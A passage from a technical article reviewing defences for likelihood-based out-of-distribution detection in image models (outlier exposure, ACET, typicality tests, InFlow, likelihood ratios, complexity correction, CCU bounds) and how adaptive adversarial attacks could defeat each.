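The fine-tuned model learns to assign low likelihood to some kinds of image, but it learns little about the images near them. The loss is computed only on unmodified outliers, so it doesn't penalize a high likelihood on a nearby image. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the choice of outliers matters. When they fine-tuned a classifier on images distorted with noise, it quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

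#### Training on attacked outliers

The obvious repair is to attack the outliers during training as well:

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma + \text{NLL}(x_{\text{in}}) - \min_{d\in S}\text{NLL}(x_{\text{out}}+d)\Big\}$$

This defence targets the likelihood-raising attack itself. It need not make the model much worse on photographs, because the images the attack reaches from noise can account for a negligible share of the model's total probability, as the coarse grid example showed.

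The closest defence that has been tested is for classifiers, which flag an outlier when they are unsure of its class. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, compared a classifier trained on ordinary outliers with one trained using ACET, which trains on outliers after an attack has raised the classifier's confidence on them. Both used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The test attack started from 200 images of uniform noise and used 500 PGD steps and 50 random restarts. The table gives AUROCs.

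| Classifier trained on | Ordinary outliers: plain noise | Ordinary outliers: attacked noise | ACET: plain noise | ACET: attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.991 | 0.025 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

Training a classifier on ordinary outliers gave almost perfect detection of noise but almost no resistance to attack, so a good result like the one for Gaussian noise under PixelCNN++ is little evidence that a model can detect attacked noise. Training on attacked outliers (ACET) made the classifier much more resistant but worse at detecting some ordinary outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.739 for ACET and 0.935 for the classifier trained on ordinary outliers.

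The protection depended on the details of training. Meinke and Hein trained another ACET model on attacked uniform noise, which should have suited this test better, and limited the change in each pixel value to 0.3 of the full range. The test attack counted as successful if it made the model more confident on a noise image than on the median real image. It succeeded on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10 and over 95% for SVHN and CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein explain that the test allowed a differently shaped set of changes, which overlapped little with the set used in training. A density model trained this way could have the same weakness.

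### Typicality tests

A typicality test rejects an NLL too far from the average $H$ for real images in either direction, so the attacker replaces the maximum with a target:

$$\min_{d\in S}\ \big(\text{NLL}(x+d) - H\big)^2$$

A two-sided test is hardly any more difficult to evade, since an attack that can raise an outlier's likelihood above the average can also stop at the average. The test is also more lenient towards noise, because a fixed false positive rate has to cover both ends. On the earlier rough estimate for Glow, a one-sided threshold at 5% is near 4.6 bits per dimension, and rejecting 2.5% at each end moves it to about 4.8. Pope and colleagues' noise scored 4.2 after the attack, below both thresholds.

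Images of house numbers start out too likely, so the attacker has to lower their log-likelihood by about 1.1 bits per dimension. Changing the pixel values of photographs by a single level lowers their log-likelihood under an ordinary Glow by 2.9 bits per dimension on average. If house numbers respond at all similarly, a one-level change would be enough for this attack too.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, defeated the test by changing image contrast, without using gradients. They used Nalisnick and colleagues' version of the test, which judges a group of images together. The AUROCs below are for groups of ten under Glow.

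| Glow trained on | Outliers | Unaltered | Contrast multiplied by | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.999 | 2 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 1.000 | 0.3 | 0.235 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.093 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 0.12 | 0.250 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered groups looked more typical than real ones. The first row is the most convincing, since a house number stays legible when its contrast is doubled. The row for noise at 2% contrast shows much less, because those images are nearly plain grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also note that typicality cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods are distributed like those of real data. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) proposes that image complexity can control a flow's likelihood arbitrarily, which would also explain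 why typicality tests fail.

Testing typicality in latent space is even easier to defeat. If the detector checks whether $z = f(x)$ lies near the shell of radius $\sqrt n$, the attacker computes

$$z' = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad x' = f^{-1}(z')$$

and needs no search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this with a Glow trained on clothing and got images that resembled the originals. Rounding and clipping could move the latent vector off the shell again, but probably not far.

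They propose a replacement that looks at correlations between latent values. For their Glow, whose latent vector has the shape 4 × 4 × 48, the method treats one image as 48 samples of a 16-dimensional vector, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores the image by

$$\tfrac12\big(-\log|\Sigma| + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|\mu\|^2 - 16\big)$$

The new score measures how far the samples are from a standard Gaussian. On groups of five, it still detected house numbers with doubled contrast perfectly, though it reached only 0.843 for the low-contrast faces. But the contrast change and the rescaling were designed to fool the older tests. Because the new score is a smooth function of the latent vector, an attacker can minimize it directly with PGD, perhaps together with the squared distance from $H$.

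### A gate in front of the flow

*InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) adds a switch $c(x)$ that equals 1 for inputs judged normal and 0 for the rest. It multiplies the scale and shift outputs of every coupling layer by $c(x)$, so when the switch is 0, each layer copies its input and the model returns the base density of the raw pixels. To set the switch, the method encodes the test inputs and a sample of real images, then runs a permutation test on the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of how much two samples differ.

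Kumar and colleagues report that this design reliably detects outliers, including adversarial attacks. Their derivation uses the fact that the switch $c(x)$ has zero derivative everywhere except at its boundary. For the same reason, the gradient gives an attack on the likelihood no information about how to turn the switch on. But the discrepancy that controls the switch has a useful gradient as long as the encoder and kernel are differentiable. An adaptive attack would first reduce the discrepancy until the switch turns on, then raise the likelihood while keeping the switch on. A test that attacks only the likelihood would therefore overstate the protection.

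### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one, $p_0$, meant to capture background statistics that say little about an image's content. An image counts as normal if the main model likes it much more than the background model does. The attacker solves

$$\max_{d\in S}\ \log p(x+d) - \log p_0(x+d)$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two models' log-likelihood gradients. Smoothing an outlier should raise both likelihoods, so the ratio mostly cancels that part of the attack, as intended. It doesn't cancel changes that exploit the peculiarities of one network.

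The ratio also lets an attacker raise the score by making the image very unlikely under the background network $p_0$. Attacks on a flow can move the likelihood further down than up, because they can lower it with no obvious limit. If even part of this drop is specific to $p_0$, the ratio can rise enormously while the main likelihood barely changes. Also requiring a minimum value of $\log p$ would block the simplest version of this attack, but the attacker could add that condition to the objective.

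Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that changes in contrast can affect likelihood ratios too. The gradient attack above would be a much harder test.

### Correcting for compressed size

Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's complexity from its NLL. With $L(x)$ for the compressed size in bits, the score is

$$\text{NLL}(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and a high score marking an outlier. This is also a kind of likelihood ratio, with the compressor as background model. Unlike a flow, a compressor has a bounded output, so the attacker can't gain without limit by making the image hard to compress.

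Arvinte and colleagues suggest that such a correction would make the density safe to use for adversarially robust outlier detection, because their attacks found no image that was both complex and likely. But the correction rewards exactly that combination, and attacked noise under Glow comes close to having it. Strong uniform noise takes about 8.2 bits per dimension as a PNG file, and changes of up to 8 levels can hardly reduce that. Their example photograph takes 6.4. If that photograph is representative, the scores under Pope and colleagues' Glow are roughly as follows:

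| Image | NLL | Compressed size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average photograph | 3.4 | 6.4 | −3.0 |
| Noise before the attack | 11 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Noise after the attack | 4.2 | 8.2 | −4.0 |

The corrected score still rejects unmodified noise. After the attack, however, the noise scores as more normal than the average photograph by about 1 bit per dimension, even though the attack was not designed to beat the correction. Under the uncorrected likelihood, the attacked noise still scored 0.8 bits worse than the average photograph. A better compressor would probably shrink the photograph but not the noise, which would increase the attacker's advantage.

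The same arithmetic raises doubts about the diffusion model, where the examples of Arvinte and colleagues give these values:

| Image | NLL | Compressed size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photograph | 3.64 | 6.42 | −2.78 |
| Attack near random noise | 5.17 | 6.65 | −1.48 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.63 | 4.82 | −3.19 |
| Latent attack | −2.65 | 3.20 | −5.85 |

Two of the three attacked images score as more normal than the photograph. Averaging over added noise would raise the corrected score in the last row to at least −3.2. The unrestricted image is the better evidence, but it is only one example.

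Arvinte and colleagues mention scaling the complexity before subtracting it, so a different weight might work better. With these numbers, a weight above about 2 ranks the photograph as the most normal of the four. At 2.8, however, their strongest unaltered noise would start to rank as more normal than the photograph. The usable range looks narrow, and these figures don't account for how much real photographs vary.

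An attack on the corrected score would maximize $\log_2 p(x+d) + L(x+d)$. PNG size has no useful gradient, so Arvinte and colleagues used a substitute in their search for complex, likely images:

$$\max_{d\in S}\ \log p(x+d) + \lambda\,\|\text{high-frequency part of } (x+d)\|^2$$

They computed the high-frequency part with a discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Their search is the closest thing to an adaptive test of the correction, but it started from photographs, so it could not show whether an outlier would pass. In their example, the search improved the corrected score from −2.78 to −3.15 while making the plain likelihood slightly worse. A proper test would start the same search from noise, under Glow.

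The score may also depend on details of the model. Serrà and colleagues had modified Glow by changing the padding and removing a normalization layer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the score's published results on the official Glow, and they don't know why the score did worse there.

### Guaranteed bounds

Every attack can fail for lack of effort, so only a proof can show that no allowed change works. Meinke and Hein obtained one by giving up flows for Gaussian mixtures, whose densities are easy to control far from the data. Their method, CCU, fits one mixture $p_i$ to the training images and another, $p_o$, to 80 Million Tiny Images, each with 100 components. The two densities then decide how far to trust a classifier with $M$ classes:

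$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)\,p_i(x) + \frac{1}{M}\,p_o(x)}{p_i(x) + p_o(x)}$$

Where $p_o$ is much larger than $p_i$, the output is close to $1/M$ for every class, whatever the network computes. The guarantee therefore limits the classifier's confidence but doesn't directly limit a likelihood.

An upper bound on the ratio $p_i/p_o$ bounds the confidence in a whole ball of radius $R$ around an outlier $x_0$. Every point in the ball is at least $d(x_0,\mu_k)-R$ from each centre $\mu_k$ of the first mixture, and its distance from each centre of the second exceeds that of $x_0$ by at most $R$. Inserting these distances gives an upper bound on $p_i$ and a lower bound on $p_o$.

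CCU was tested on 200 noise images, using the largest ball around each in which its confidence provably stays below $1.1/M$, or 11% for ten classes. The ACET comparison used the same balls. No attack can succeed against CCU inside these balls, and PGD failed every time. CCU's classification error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, against 5.6% for an ordinary network. However, CCU also gives 5.3% of real CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below the bound, so its guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.947, although the measured value was 1.000.

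The distance $d$ is measured relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. A certified ball is therefore an ellipsoid in pixel space, up to 1,000 times as wide along the most variable direction as along the least variable ones. It includes large changes in overall brightness but only small changes in fine detail. Likelihood-raising attacks gain most from the directions with little variance, where the ball is narrowest, so it may not contain every change of up to 8 levels.

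#### How far from the data

A second result holds for any input that is far enough from all training images. Let $\sigma$ be the width of the relevant component of $p_i$, $\theta$ the width of the relevant component of $p_o$, and $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$. The confidence is at most $(1+\eta)/M$ if the distance to the nearest training image is at least

$$d(x_{\text{near}},\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\Big[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\Delta}\Big] + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt\Delta}\sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{M-1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k}{\beta}\Big)}$$

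where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the centres of the two components, $x_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest training image, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta$ are the heights of the components. Training keeps $\theta$ at twice the largest $\sigma$ or more, so $\Delta$ is at least 3.

In high dimensions this distance is large. Suppose every component of $p_i$ has width $\sigma$ and every component of $p_o$ has width $2\sigma$. For 3,072 values, the ratio of heights contains a factor of $2^{3072}$, and the last term is about $53\sigma$. A typical training image lies about $55\sigma$ from the centre of its component. The guarantee then starts at about $109\sigma$ from the nearest training image, plus 1.24 times the distance between the centres. Two random draws from the same component are only about $78\sigma$ apart. The result therefore covers images far outside the data but not closer outliers, for which only the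 ball bound can help.

#### A bound on the likelihood itself

Half of the ball calculation applies directly to a likelihood filter. For a Gaussian mixture used by itself as the density model,

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p_i(x) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \exp\Big(-\frac{\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big)$$

If the right-hand side is below the filter's threshold, no likelihood-raising attack within the ball can succeed. This would be a guarantee for an exact density, but the model is much simpler than Glow or PixelCNN++. CCU's good results on ordinary outliers don't show how such a filter would perform, because CCU also relies on a classifier and a second mixture fitted to outliers. Meinke and Hein hoped to use more powerful generative models in the same way, but saw no direct way to control a flow's likelihood far from its training data.
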